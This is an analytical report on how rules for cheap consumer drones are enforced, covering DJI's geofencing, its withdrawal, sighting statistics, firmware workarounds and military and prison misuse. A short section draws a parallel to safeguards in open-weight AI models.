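# Enforcing rules on cheap, widespread drones, and what the record implies for open-weight AI

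## What makes rules on consumer drones hard to enforce?

A consumer drone is a small unmanned aircraft that the public can buy in shops and fly by remote control. Most have four rotors, a rechargeable battery and a camera, and people use them for holiday films, property photographs, roof inspections and racing. Governments regulate them because a drone can hit an aeroplane, fall on a crowd, ground the aircraft fighting a wildfire or carry contraband over a prison wall. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones and all other civil flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares common rules for the EU, and national aviation authorities enforce them. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) has the same role as the FAA but shares enforcement with the police.

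The basic rules are short, but they are hard to enforce on millions of cheap drones whose owners mostly have no pilot's licence, launch from wherever they are and leave little trace.

### What a drone costs and how it flies

The DJI Mini 4K, an entry-level model from the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, routinely sells for under $300, according to the trade site DroneXL. Engadget's *The best drone for 2026* ranks the $759 DJI Mini 4 Pro first. The FAA estimates in its 2026 forecast of drone numbers that drones for business use cost about $5,000 to $50,000. These come with ground stations and data-processing software, while cheap consumer drones come with a handheld radio controller and a basic camera, and use the buyer's own phone or tablet as the screen.

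The operator steers with two sticks on a controller, which sends commands to the drone by radio and receives the camera's picture in return (DJI, *Mavic Mini User Manual*, 2019). A small computer on the drone, called the flight controller, turns each command into changes in rotor speed. For example, if the rear rotors spin faster than the front ones, the drone tips and moves forward. The phone app shows the camera's view, the battery level and the strength of the satellite signal, as a beginner's guide from Purdue University illustrates.

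Satellite positioning has replaced most of the skill once needed to fly a drone. A receiver measures how long signals from several GPS satellites take to arrive and calculates the drone's position from the differences, usually to within a few metres. DJI notes that the Mavic Mini also uses a downward-facing vision system for this purpose. The flight controller keeps comparing the measured position with the intended one and corrects for wind, so the drone hovers in place when the operator lets go of the sticks. Two enforcement measures use the same position data. Geofencing software compares the drone's position with a map and warns the operator about marked areas or prevents the drone from flying in them. Remote ID is a radio message that a drone sends in flight, giving its identifier, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point.

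A beginner needs very little preparation to fly a consumer drone. Digital Camera World's *These are probably the best cheap drones to get started with* describes how the 135-gram DJI Neo takes off from the owner's hand and hovers by itself. TechRadar reports that American shops still stock it despite an import ban on newer DJI models, and that its owner need not register it before flying. The buyer can charge the battery, install an app, activate the drone over the internet and be flying within the hour, without an official having to see the drone or its owner.

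### The main American rules

US law separates flying for fun from everything else. Anyone who flies for work needs a remote pilot certificate, which requires a knowledge test, and must register each drone individually. Hobbyists fly under a lighter set of conditions, which the FAA's *Recreational Flyers & Community-Based Organizations* lists:

- Owners must register any drone that weighs 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or more, and a drone that needs registration must also broadcast Remote ID, except at certain recognised flying sites.
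- In uncontrolled airspace the ceiling is 400 feet (about 120 metres).
- In controlled airspace, which surrounds many airports, the flyer needs the FAA's permission beforehand and can request it through an app.
- The flyer must keep the drone in sight, or have a companion who does, and give way to other aircraft.
- Every hobbyist must pass a free safety test and carry the proof.

Registration costs $5 and covers all of a hobbyist's drones, but hobbyists do not have to register drones that weigh less than 250 grams. This threshold has shaped the market. The Mini 4K and the Mini 4 Pro both weigh just under it, and manufacturers advertise the fact. Hobbyists who fly these drones must still follow most of the rules, including the height limit, the airport rule and every closure of airspace, but the drones carry no registration number that could connect a breach to a person.

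Temporary flight restrictions are the hardest of these rules to follow by habit. They are short-term bans on flight over places such as a wildfire, a stadium or the site of a presidential visit. During the 2026 football World Cup, for example, the FAA closed the airspace within 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) of host stadiums, up to 3,000 feet, on match days. A park that was open to drones on Friday could be off limits on Saturday with nothing on the ground to show it. Flyers are responsible for finding out, and the FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* tells them to check the official notices before every flight.

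### Why breaches are easier to see in crewed aviation

Aviation regulators developed their methods for a much smaller fleet. The FAA estimates that the United States had 213,756 active general aviation aircraft in 2024, a category that includes private aeroplanes, helicopters and business jets but not airline aircraft. Its drone figures for 2025 are about 1.55 million in the active recreational fleet, 424,516 registered for other uses and perhaps 885,000 below the registration weight, or roughly thirteen drones for every general aviation aircraft. The recreational figure is also very uncertain. The FAA's high estimate, 1.93 million, is more than four times its low estimate of 0.41 million.

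Pilots of crewed aircraft are also numerous. The FAA counted 887,519 at the end of 2025, although 370,286 were students, whose certificates no longer expire. Unlike drone hobbyists, each of these pilots has trained under an instructor, appears in a federal file and holds a certificate that took time and money to earn and that the FAA can suspend or revoke. A hobbyist has no such certificate to lose, and has to show proof of the safety test only if a police officer or FAA official asks for it.

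Crewed aircraft also need somewhere to land. The FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025) lists 19,482 US airports, of which 5,146 are open to the public and 527 have control towers. In most controlled airspace, an aircraft must carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that continually broadcasts its position (FAA, *Equip ADS-B*). A pilot who strays into closed airspace therefore tends to show up on a controller's screen, and the aircraft eventually lands at an airfield where someone can read its tail number.

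Hobbyists mostly fly drones away from recognised flying sites. In the FAA's survey for 2025, those who fly drones and not model aeroplanes reported an average of 26 flights in the year, only three of them at such a site. A typical flight lasted 18 minutes, at a height of about 187 feet. The FAA surveyed only registered owners, and 22 percent of those it invited took part, so the averages leave out the people least inclined to follow rules. Nobody has to report a drone flight afterwards. As a result, pilots of light aircraft face traffic that never appears on their cockpit displays. General Aviation News (2026), drawing on a federal audit report, calls this a bigger challenge than the traffic that does appear.

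An investigator who arrives after such a flight has little evidence to work with. For *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed inspectors at 11 FAA district offices, who said their most useful evidence came from state and local police. Yet nine of the 11 law enforcement bodies that GAO consulted said officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what information to give the FAA. The country has tens of thousands of police agencies, and the FAA had no consistent way of briefing them. These interviews predate Remote ID, and the FAA expanded its police outreach in 2020, but it still depends on police because its inspectors are almost never present when a drone takes off.

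### Where a rule can take hold

A government that wants to keep drones out of a given place can start by regulating someone other than the pilot. Several parties handle a drone before it flies, and each is a possible point of control, meaning an actor or step on which someone can impose a rule.

| Point of control | Main measure | What the measure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Geofencing | The maker keeps the map current and the owner leaves the software alone |
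| Importer | Import ban | Customs officers can recognise the goods |
| Seller | Sales ban | Buyers have no other source, such as the second-hand market |
| Owner | Registration | The owner comes forward with a name and address |
| Operator | Remote ID | The drone transmits and someone within range is listening |
| Airspace | Detection, sometimes followed by interception | Sensors cover the site and the law lets their user act |
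| Police and regulator | Fine, seizure or prosecution | Somebody can identify the operator and prove the flight |

The number of parties involved grows from the upper rows to the lower ones. One manufacturer can put geofencing on every drone it sells with a single software release, whereas police have to find operators one at a time. This makes manufacturers an attractive target for regulation, but the FAA estimates that China controls roughly 90 percent of the world's commercial drone market, and the American regulator has little direct power over a factory in Shenzhen. It can set conditions for the US market, or the government can stop the drones at the border. Most American drone makers still rely on Chinese suppliers for motors, batteries and flight controllers.

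Control through the manufacturer also weakens once the owner has the drone. The manufacturer may provide a way past the flight limits for people with a good reason to fly. DJI's manual for the Mini 4 Pro (2024), for example, covers both restricted zones and how to unlock them. Owners may also find ways around the limits that the manufacturer did not intend.

Several of the measures depend on one another. A Remote ID signal gives a police officer an identifier and a location, but the officer needs a registration record to match the identifier to a name, and authorities need that name to issue a fine. Federal law allows civil penalties of up to $75,000 per violation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but the threat of a fine does little to deter people who expect to stay anonymous. If many owners skip registration, Remote ID and penalties therefore become less effective too.

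### Careless operators and determined evaders

People in the drone trade sort offenders into the "clueless, careless, and criminal", a phrase that Autonomy Global's *Hammer and Nails* uses of flights near stadiums and emergency crews. For enforcement, the important division is between careless operators, who break a rule through ignorance or indifference and would usually obey a clear warning or block, and determined evaders, who know the rule and will spend money or effort to defeat it. A tourist who launches from a hotel car park without checking for a flight restriction is careless, while a smuggler who delivers phones to a prison is an evader.

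Geofencing can stop a tourist but fail to stop a smuggler. A tourist whose drone won't take off has no strong reason to fly there and gives up. The smuggler expects to be paid for the delivery and weighs that payment against the effort and expense of getting around the block, which might mean altering the software or buying a drone without geofencing. The smuggler faces a similar choice with registration and Remote ID. The risk of losing a $300 drone adds little deterrence because the smuggler can absorb the loss as a business expense.

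In practice, the FAA assumes that most offenders are careless. The agency told Congress in its *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) that it generally counsels people it finds flying unregistered drones and reserves fines for high-profile cases, such as interference with crewed aircraft or flights near large crowds. It has since moved towards legal action as the default in qualifying cases.

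Compliance rates are also hard to interpret without knowing which flights cause the harm. Suppose people make 1,000 forbidden flights a year around a city, 950 of them careless and 50 deliberate, and a software block stops 90 percent of the careless flights but only 10 percent of the deliberate ones. In this invented example, the total falls by 86 percent, to 140, but 45 of the 50 deliberate flights still go ahead. An airport would have good reason to be pleased, because a drone does the same damage to an engine whatever its operator intended. A prison governor would notice almost no change, because smuggling flights are deliberate.

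People can also move between groups. A hobbyist who runs into a block while trying to film a wedding may search online for a way around it, and if someone has already published an easy one, the hobbyist only has to follow the instructions. Enforcement depends heavily on tamper resistance, the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a product that the user holds.

### The parallel with open-weight AI models

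An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them.

Regulators of open-weight AI models face a problem similar to the FAA's. A small number of developers supply a large number of users, the safeguards are built into the product, and users can tamper with it in private. Drones are a useful comparison because governments and manufacturers have already tried most of the obvious remedies on them, and the results are on record. American owners have had to register since December 2015, and the FAA has fully enforced Remote ID since March 2024. The comparison is weakest where it depends on drones being physical objects. A factory has to build each drone, a carrier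 has to ship it, and it has to appear in the sky over the place where it causes trouble, whereas a model is a file that its holder can copy at almost no cost and run out of sight.

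## Did manufacturers' geofencing keep drones out of forbidden airspace?

DJI began building geofencing into its drones in 2013. For more than a decade the software stopped owners from taking off near airports, prisons and other sensitive sites unless they unlocked the area first. DJI then replaced most of these blocks with warnings, in parts of Europe from January 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. DJI handled more than a million requests to lift the blocks in 2024, according to The Associated Press' *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*. But nobody has published a sound estimate of how many forbidden flights the blocks prevented, and the available figures conflict.

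### How DJI's system worked

Leswing (2015) explains in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* that DJI's software warned the operator through the app if the drone's GPS position fell in or near a zone on its map. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, the software also prevented drones from taking off inside the strictest zones and made drones that flew up to the boundary slow down and hover. If a drone got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and while it descended the operator could steer it sideways but not make it climb.

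Most zones were less strict. heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*, from a British drone retailer, lists the types that DJI used:

| Zone and colour in the app | Effect on the flight | How the operator could proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted (red) | Warning, and no flight | Apply to DJI, normally with proof of permission |
| Authorisation (blue) | Warning, and limited flight by default | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
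| Altitude (grey) | Warning or a cap on height | Stay below the cap |
| Enhanced warning (orange) | Prompt to unlock at the time of flight | Accept the prompt, with no verified account or internet connection |
| Warning (yellow) | Message only | Carry on |

The unlock procedure served operators such as an airline using a drone to inspect its own aircraft. Leswing reports that operators could verify an account with a phone number and a credit card, which made it harder to unlock a zone anonymously. DJI staff reviewed applications for restricted zones by hand and issued unlocking licences.

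Temporary flight restrictions were harder to handle because the map had to change from day to day. In November 2015 DJI began taking live data on these closures from AirMap, a company that supplied digital airspace maps. Hunterbrook Media notes that the drone still had to be online before the flight to receive new closures. A drone last connected a week earlier would not have the closure for a wildfire that broke out yesterday, so its software would let it fly there. Some owners also installed modified software that removed the limits.

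### A voluntary system at one dominant company

DJI's first geofencing zones, in 2013, covered airports. DJI expanded the system after one of its Phantom drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Within days it announced an update that would disable its drones over Washington and mark no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory, but according to Fortune (2015), most owners could decline it and would miss only later features. The November 2015 release added live closures and a self-service unlock, and DJI added more zones in 2016.

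US law never required geofencing. After pilots reported drones near airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy airport on three consecutive days in August 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require it on every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled. Almost ten years later, the FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer whom Leswing interviewed, suggested that manufacturers were adopting geofencing partly to hold off harsher legislation.

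3D Robotics, then a rival of DJI, released its own geofencing in the same week as DJI's 2015 update. But Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told The Associated Press that by 2025 no other manufacturer was enabling it. Geofencing's coverage of American airspace therefore depended on DJI's share of the drones flying there.

The best data on this come from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. Its A83 project gathered Remote ID signals with 166 sensors at 64 locations. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones detected, the American manufacturer Skydio slightly more than 1 percent, and all others less than 2.4 percent.

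That figure probably overstates DJI's share, because the sensors could detect only drones that broadcast Remote ID, and home-built drones and many racing drones don't. DroneXL (2026) puts DJI's share of sales at 76 to 90 percent. Even at the bottom of that range, DJI's software ran on about three in four new drones.

### How DJI withdrew the blocks

DJI took a year to withdraw its own zones. On 4 January 2024 it announced that it was replacing them with official maps in ten countries: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, France, Lithuania, Switzerland and the UK (DJI, 2024). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. In January 2025 DJI extended the change to the remaining EU countries and, from 13 January, to the United States (DJI, 2025). The US update came four days after a small DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires.

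DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into enhanced warning zones, which operators could enter after dismissing an alert. It confirmed to The Verge, for the article *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, that it no longer blocked flights at any American location, including the White House. It is less clear whether DJI removed all its blocks in Britain. Maps of Gatwick Airport from heliguy show several kinds of DJI zone before the update and only an enhanced warning zone afterwards, but The Verge mentions reports that mandatory no-fly zones remained around UK airports.

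To get the new maps, owners had to connect the flight app to the internet and accept the update, so some drones presumably kept the old blocks for weeks or months.

DJI gave several reasons for the change. One was that official maps had become available. DJI said that from January 2024, European rules required every manufacturer to let users download and display the zones drawn by national authorities. The rules did not require manufacturers to block flights. According to EASA's *Geo-Zones*, pilots must check the zones themselves before flying. DJI also argued that regulators everywhere hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that Remote ID now gave American authorities a way to enforce their own rules.

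DJI also had practical reasons for dropping the zones. Welsh told The Associated Press that staff were working around the clock on unlock requests and that the volume had become "really hard to handle". The change would also save money on staff, according to an interview in The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* left open whether American import restrictions on DJI had played a part. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned to make the change months earlier.

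### Would a warning do as well as a block?

The most informed critic was Brendan Schulman, who had run DJI's global policy before Welsh. He expected the greatest effect among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions, and wrote that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. He does not identify that evidence in the posts The Verge quotes. DJI cited no study either when The Verge asked whether it had analysed the risks before acting. The company referred to the history of geofencing and to Remote ID, and Welsh added that there had been "no evidence of increased risk" from the European change.

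Remote ID is an imperfect substitute for geofencing because it doesn't stop a drone from taking off and doesn't always cover the lightest ones. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) points out that geofencing had applied to models under 250 grams, but their owners can turn Remote ID off. After DJI's update, a person could fly one of these drones over an airport with neither a block nor an identifying signal.

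Companies that sell detection equipment also predicted more incursions, though they stand to gain if airports believe them. Tom Adams of DroneShield wrote that "we will most certainly see an increase", in an article quoted by Commercial UAV News.

Much of this dispute is about how careless operators respond to warnings. An alert may work almost as well as a block for a tourist who doesn't know an airport is nearby, but a hobbyist who knows about the airport and considers the risk trivial will dismiss the alert and fly. Neither DJI nor its critics have published figures on how often people turn back after a warning.

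### Flights in forbidden places while the blocks still applied

An earlier ASSURE project, A50, shows that geofencing never kept every drone out of forbidden airspace. For ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), researchers ran seven Remote ID sensors at five places in Indiana and Florida from November 2023 to November 2024. They recorded 3,216 drones and about 6,300 flights.

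On 24 July 2024 the FAA closed airspace over Indianapolis for a VIP visit. During the closure, sensors detected two DJI drones inside the area, with some activity within 0.1 nautical miles (about 185 metres) of its centre. The researchers suspected that police were flying one of them. They were more concerned about the other, which was poorly placed for watching over the site. In Terre Haute, another drone took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then the county jail.

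Some drones also flew above height limits. Around some airports, the FAA publishes a grid of the maximum heights at which it can approve drone flights without further safety analysis. The researchers detected 376 flights within the grid at Terre Haute's airport, and 99 of them (26 percent) exceeded the height for their square.

These cases show that drones could be in a legally closed area while DJI's blocks were in force. They do not prove that the software malfunctioned, because an operator might have had permission and unlocked the zone, or DJI's map might not have covered the area.

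The A50 researchers nevertheless predicted that removing the blocks would "likely increase incursions" into temporarily restricted areas, airports and protected sites. They reasoned that DJI's drones were very numerous and people were already flying over restricted places. The forecast is plausible, but their data ended about two months before the American change, and they wrote that the change's exact effect was unknown. The flights they cited are also some evidence against the old system, because they took place while it was running.

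The follow-on A83 project was better placed to test the forecast because its first reporting period, November 2024 to December 2025, spans the American withdrawal. However, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, which summarises that period, calls the findings preliminary and does not compare flights before and after January 2025.

Comparing A83's results with those from Terre Haute does not support DroneXL's comment that DJI's geofencing "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions". Unmanned Airspace reports that 58 percent of operations in A83 went above the FAA's grid heights, more than double the 26 percent at Terre Haute. But the lower figure comes from a single airport and the higher one from a network of 64 locations. The percentage also depends on what is counted. At Terre Haute, 26 percent of flights broke the limit at some point, but 38 percent of individual position messages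 came from above it. Many drones there exceeded the grid heights while geofencing was still active.

### American sighting reports since the withdrawal

The FAA has published reports of drones near airports for every quarter since late 2019. It receives more than 100 a month from pilots, the public and police, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. In the first quarter after the withdrawal, January to March 2025, reports rose to 411 from 327 a year earlier. This 26 percent increase, which The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) described as a surge, seemed to confirm the critics' fears.

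The rise did not last. There were 320 reports in the first quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than before the withdrawal, and the April-to-June total fell from 617 in 2025 to 601 in 2026 (Magill, 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*). The doubling in that title is from winter to spring, and reports tend to climb every year as the weather warms. The wave of mysterious drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 may better explain the bump in early 2025, since it made national news and gave people a reason to watch for drones.

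Sightings are a poor measure of forbidden flights, so a flat number of sightings does not show that geofencing was useless. An airline crew approaching Newark reported a drone in June 2026, but the FAA and police found no evidence of one. Many reports also describe objects at 3,000 feet or higher, but only 5.3 percent of operations in the A83 data were above 500 feet. A count of sightings near airports would also leave out low flights over prisons or power stations.

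Wildfire records show a much larger change. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) reports 218 drone sightings over active American wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 over an earlier seven-year period. But 184 of the 218 came from the Los Angeles fires, which were already burning when DJI released its update. After the collision there, the FBI and local agencies brought in equipment that could detect a drone as soon as it was switched on, and in one day they made 49 detections and intercepts. DJI's removal of its geofencing blocks and the arrival of the new equipment came at almost the same time, over the same fires, so their effects on the count are hard to separate. The rest of the country had 34 sightings in 2025, compared with a nationwide average of about 18 a year over the earlier period. That increase may reflect the removal of the blocks, or just more fires near towns.

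### Conflicting figures from Europe

Europe should offer a cleaner test, because DJI removed its blocks there earlier and not everywhere at once. Switzerland has the most useful yearly figures. Its aviation office received 68 reports of potential conflicts between drones and aircraft in 2024, the first year without the blocks, according to FOCA's *Airborne conflicts with drones* (2025). The total was similar in 2022 and 2023, and averaged about 66 in 2017 to 2019. The number of registered drone and model aircraft pilots rose by 39 percent during 2024, from 67,838 to 94,403.

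This is consistent with DJI's statement that there was no evidence the change increased risk. But with so few reports, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. FOCA also suggests that the public had become more aware of the rules, which could have offset some of the harm from removing the blocks.

In Britain, by contrast, reports of unidentified drones at airports rose. PoliticsHome (2025) found through a freedom of information request that officials received 43 in 2023, 70 in 2024 and 83 in roughly the first nine months of 2025. The 63 percent rise in 2024 coincides with DJI's change. But if DJI did keep its hard blocks around British airports, their removal cannot explain the increase.

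Germany's air traffic control company, DFS, recorded 161 disruptions by drones in 2024 and 225 in 2025. Both years fall after the withdrawal, so the figures can't show whether disruptions were less common before it. DFS's *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2026) reports that federal police units received detection systems in 2025, which might explain the increase. Disruptions reached 108 in the first four months of 2026, up from 47 a year earlier, according to osna.fm's *Drone Attacks Double at German Airports, Prompting Call for Stronger Airspace Security*. Any effect of DJI's update should have begun to appear in 2024, unless owners were very slow to install it.

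A project by the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, using antennas in several European cities, recorded 3,833 close encounters between drones and crewed aircraft in 2024, up from 1,743 in 2023. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Recorded encounters between drones, piloted aircraft in European cities “doubled in 2024”*, an encounter means any approach within one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres). But a legal drone flight can meet that definition, and the total would also rise if more people flew drones or the project added antennas.

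### Why nobody can isolate the effect

The American and European figures have the same difficulties. More drones in the air produce more incidents, even if each owner behaves as before. The FAA's automated system for flights near US airports issued 9.2 percent more approvals from January to November 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

Better detection has a similar effect on the count. The sheriff's office in Suffolk County, New York, stepped up its monitoring around a local airport in January 2025, the same month as DJI's American update, Newsday (2026) reports. Its incident reports for that year mention property photographers and hobbyists, whom a block might well have stopped, but they cannot show how many such flights the office would have missed in 2024. Newcastle Airport recorded 165 drone flights in its restricted zone by November 2025, up from 35 in 2024, according to BBC News'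 *Newcastle Airport issues drone warning after huge rise* (2025), but that rise came a year too late to match the British withdrawal closely.

Records also differ between authorities. Luftfahrtmagazin's *Drones at German airports* reports that the German Aerospace Center called for central and uniform documentation after analysing incidents at the airports.

A convincing study would use the same sensors before and after the change and count incursions per flight, so that a larger fleet did not distort the result. It could use drones from other manufacturers as a comparison group, since they lost no blocks in January 2025, but they make up so little of American traffic that the sample would be small. Another study could compare countries that lost the blocks in January 2024 with those that kept them for another year.

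### What the blocks cost

Geofencing also stopped people who were allowed to fly. DJI based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match the FAA's airspace, so its app could show a restriction where none applied or miss one that did. Official maps correct that mismatch but are also incomplete. Heliports are often missing from standard charts and flight-planning apps, and nearly 30 percent of the A83 data points were closer to a heliport than to an airport.

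A pilot could also get the FAA's approval for a flight near an airport instantly through an app, but then have to wait while DJI's staff reviewed a separate application. DJI says these delays were worst for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The company had an interest in stressing this and gave no count of delayed emergency flights, but manual review takes time, and a fire crew that needs a drone over a burning building cannot wait for it.

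Geofencing also depended on the voluntary cooperation of DJI, a foreign company that the US government was trying to push out of the market. DJI paid for maps and staff that its competitors did without. Because the FAA had never required the blocks, it had no rule to enforce when DJI removed them. Experts who spoke to The Associated Press want the FAA to consider making geofencing compulsory for all manufacturers, but the agency declined to say whether it was considering this. A mandate would take the decision away from DJI, but someone would still have to keep the maps current and answer the million requests a year.

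## How do operators get around built-in limits?

DJI's blocks worked only on DJI drones running DJI's software, so an operator could avoid them by changing either the drone or the software. American owners have not needed to do this since DJI withdrew its blocks, but registration and Remote ID requirements still apply, and some workarounds are used to evade those instead.

### What each escape costs the user

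Buying another brand without the limit takes no technical skill, though the buyer may have to accept a worse camera or a shorter range. Staying under the 250-gram threshold is nearly as easy, but it avoids only registration and Remote ID. A very light drone also carries little and is hard to fly in wind.

Operators can get around built-in limits by altering the software on a drone they already own. Building a drone from parts takes more time and practical skill, but the builder chooses the software and can leave out every limit.

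The most demanding way around the limits is to fly without radio signals that reveal position. A drone can follow a stored route, which means giving up live control, or take commands through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it, as some do in Ukraine. If an operator only switches off the identification signal, a receiver can still detect the ordinary radio link between controller and drone.

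| Escape | Cost to the user | Limit avoided | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another make | Possibly a worse drone | Geofencing | Small share of detected US flights |
| Under 250 grams | Less payload, poor in wind | Registration and Remote ID, for US hobbyists | About 885,000 US drones, but the owners' motives are unknown |
| Altered software | From nothing to hundreds of dollars, plus the warranty | Geofencing, height caps, identification signals | No civilian count; Russian developers claim 250,000 |
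| Home-built drone | Parts, time and skill | Any limit the maker would have installed | No reliable count |
| No revealing radio signals | Live control, or a trailing cable | Remote ID and radio detection | No civilian count |

### The market in altered software

By 2017, drone owners could buy products that removed DJI's limits. Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software* describes a small online business in Russia that sold add-on circuits and software for several DJI models. Some customers paid hundreds of dollars. The products let customers fly inside DJI's strictest zones, even directly over a runway, and the seller said some products also removed limits on height and speed.

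Customers paid largely for convenience. There were other ways around the zones, but some disabled useful functions such as automatic return to the take-off point. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who had ordered from the site, told Vice, "Everyone wants an easy tool they can just click on, or pay for." Finisterre was also selling an altered DJI drone on eBay, according to DroneLife (2017).

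The seller's spokesperson said the idea came from his own aerial video company, which DJI's zones had stopped from filming where local authorities had approved the flights. That account is self-serving but plausible, because AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, had evaluated DJI's zones and found that some imposed restrictions with no safety benefit.

DJI's head of policy told DroneLife that the headlines came from "a very small minority of customers". DJI had an interest in playing the problem down, and neither it nor the seller gave a number.

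DJI responded in a statement that a recent software update for all its drones had fixed the reported problems, and that it would keep patching new ones without announcing them. It also warned that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications.

### Why DJI could not fix drones it had already sold

An update fixes a weakness in a drone's limits only if the owner installs it and keeps it. Murison (2017), in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, reports that older versions of DJI's software were widely available and that owners could reinstall them. One person who modified drones told Murison that the fix had come out weeks earlier and had made no difference to his group.

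DJI had more control over drones still in the factory, because it could install corrected software before selling them. To gain some control over drones already in use, it announced in May 2017 that owners would have to log in and activate them. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) explains that a drone whose owner refused would lose its live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. Presumably this affected only owners who had installed the new software.

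The war in Ukraine showed that limits added to new drones don't automatically reach old ones. DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that picked up an identification signal from its drones, an early form of Remote ID, and showed where the operator was standing. Ukraine believed Russia was using AeroScope to find and kill drone operators. DJI said in March 2022 that nobody could turn the signal off, but by May Ukrainian operators had a free program that did so, according to C4ISRNET. Around June, new DJI drones began arriving with software that prevented operators from turning it off. Drones already at the front did not change automatically, although some DJI measures threatened to make older ones visible again.

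### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State, the armed group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria, bought consumer drones and modified them to drop small explosives. One such model, a DJI Phantom, costs a little over $800, according to The National. Rassler reports that the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month at the peak in spring 2017. Military officials believed the attacks killed more than a dozen people in all.

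The group hid its purchases by spreading them across countries. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that tracks weapons, traced nine recovered drones to seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. One of the drones was bought through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated that November, apparently in the United Kingdom. Investigators found it soon afterwards in Tal Afar, Iraq. The recorded activation location may be wrong because internet users can disguise where they are.

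Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria in late February 2017. Gizmodo doubted that the zones would do much, because the extremists also flew other brands and home-made aircraft. It suspected that DJI was mainly trying to counter bad publicity.

The timing supports the doubters. The bombing campaign peaked after the zones appeared, and in June a fighter opposing the group near Raqqa still described 15 or 16 attacks a day. Reported sightings had fallen to seven a month by September, but American aircraft probably contributed more to that decline than the zones did. Over the summer they had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders. CTC Sentinel (2025), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, attributes much of the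 decline to American jamming. The zones may still have grounded some drones, but nobody has shown how many.

Rassler also cites a report that the group had found ways around a no-fly zone covering Mosul, though he was unsure whether these workarounds were effective. If they weren't, the group still had its home-made aircraft.

### Altered DJI drones in Ukraine and Russia

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use DJI drones, although DJI stopped selling to both countries in April 2022. Buyers generally obtain the drones through third parties and alter their software, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

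The largest reported operation is Russian. In July 2023, a group of volunteers released altered software for the DJI Mavic 3 that removed no-fly zones and limits on height and distance, and switched off the identification signal. The number of drones the group claimed to have altered rose from 90,000 in August 2024 to about 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May, according to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*.

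Nobody has verified these figures. DroneXL (2024) reports that Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, doubted the first. Shakirov considers them realistic because about 500 drones a day, spread over more than 400 service centres, is only one or two per centre. This arithmetic shows only that the claim is feasible.

Instead of putting its software online, the group had service centres install it from special laptops connected to the group's servers, apparently to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. This made the servers a point of control over the group's own operation. In 2025, attackers broke into them and shut them down, and the group told its centres to stop using the laptops until further notice.

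These numbers show that altering drones can become routine when an army wants it done. They are weak evidence about civilians, who have no network of technicians and whose lives don't depend on hiding from artillery.

### Drone deliveries to prisons

Outside war, smugglers are the best-documented operators determined to get around drone limits, but official statistics rarely count their deliveries. The prison and probation service for England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026 (HMPPS, 2026). It counts an incident when staff see a drone, whether the drone is dropping a package, taking photographs or lying wrecked in the yard. Several drones seen together count as one incident, and a drone that staff only hear is not counted.

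In November 2025, a member of parliament asked how often drones had delivered weapons and drugs. In the justice ministry's written answer, *Prisons*, Richards (2025) referred the member to the incident count.

The latest British total is 13 percent lower than the previous year's 1,712 incidents. That earlier figure was a 43 percent increase, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Prison Services records 43 per cent annual increase in drone incidents*. HMPPS warns that a rise may only reflect more focused reporting, and less focused reporting could also explain a fall. Drug finds rose 1 percent to 26,630, the highest in the series, but drugs also enter by other routes and the number found depends on how hard staff search.

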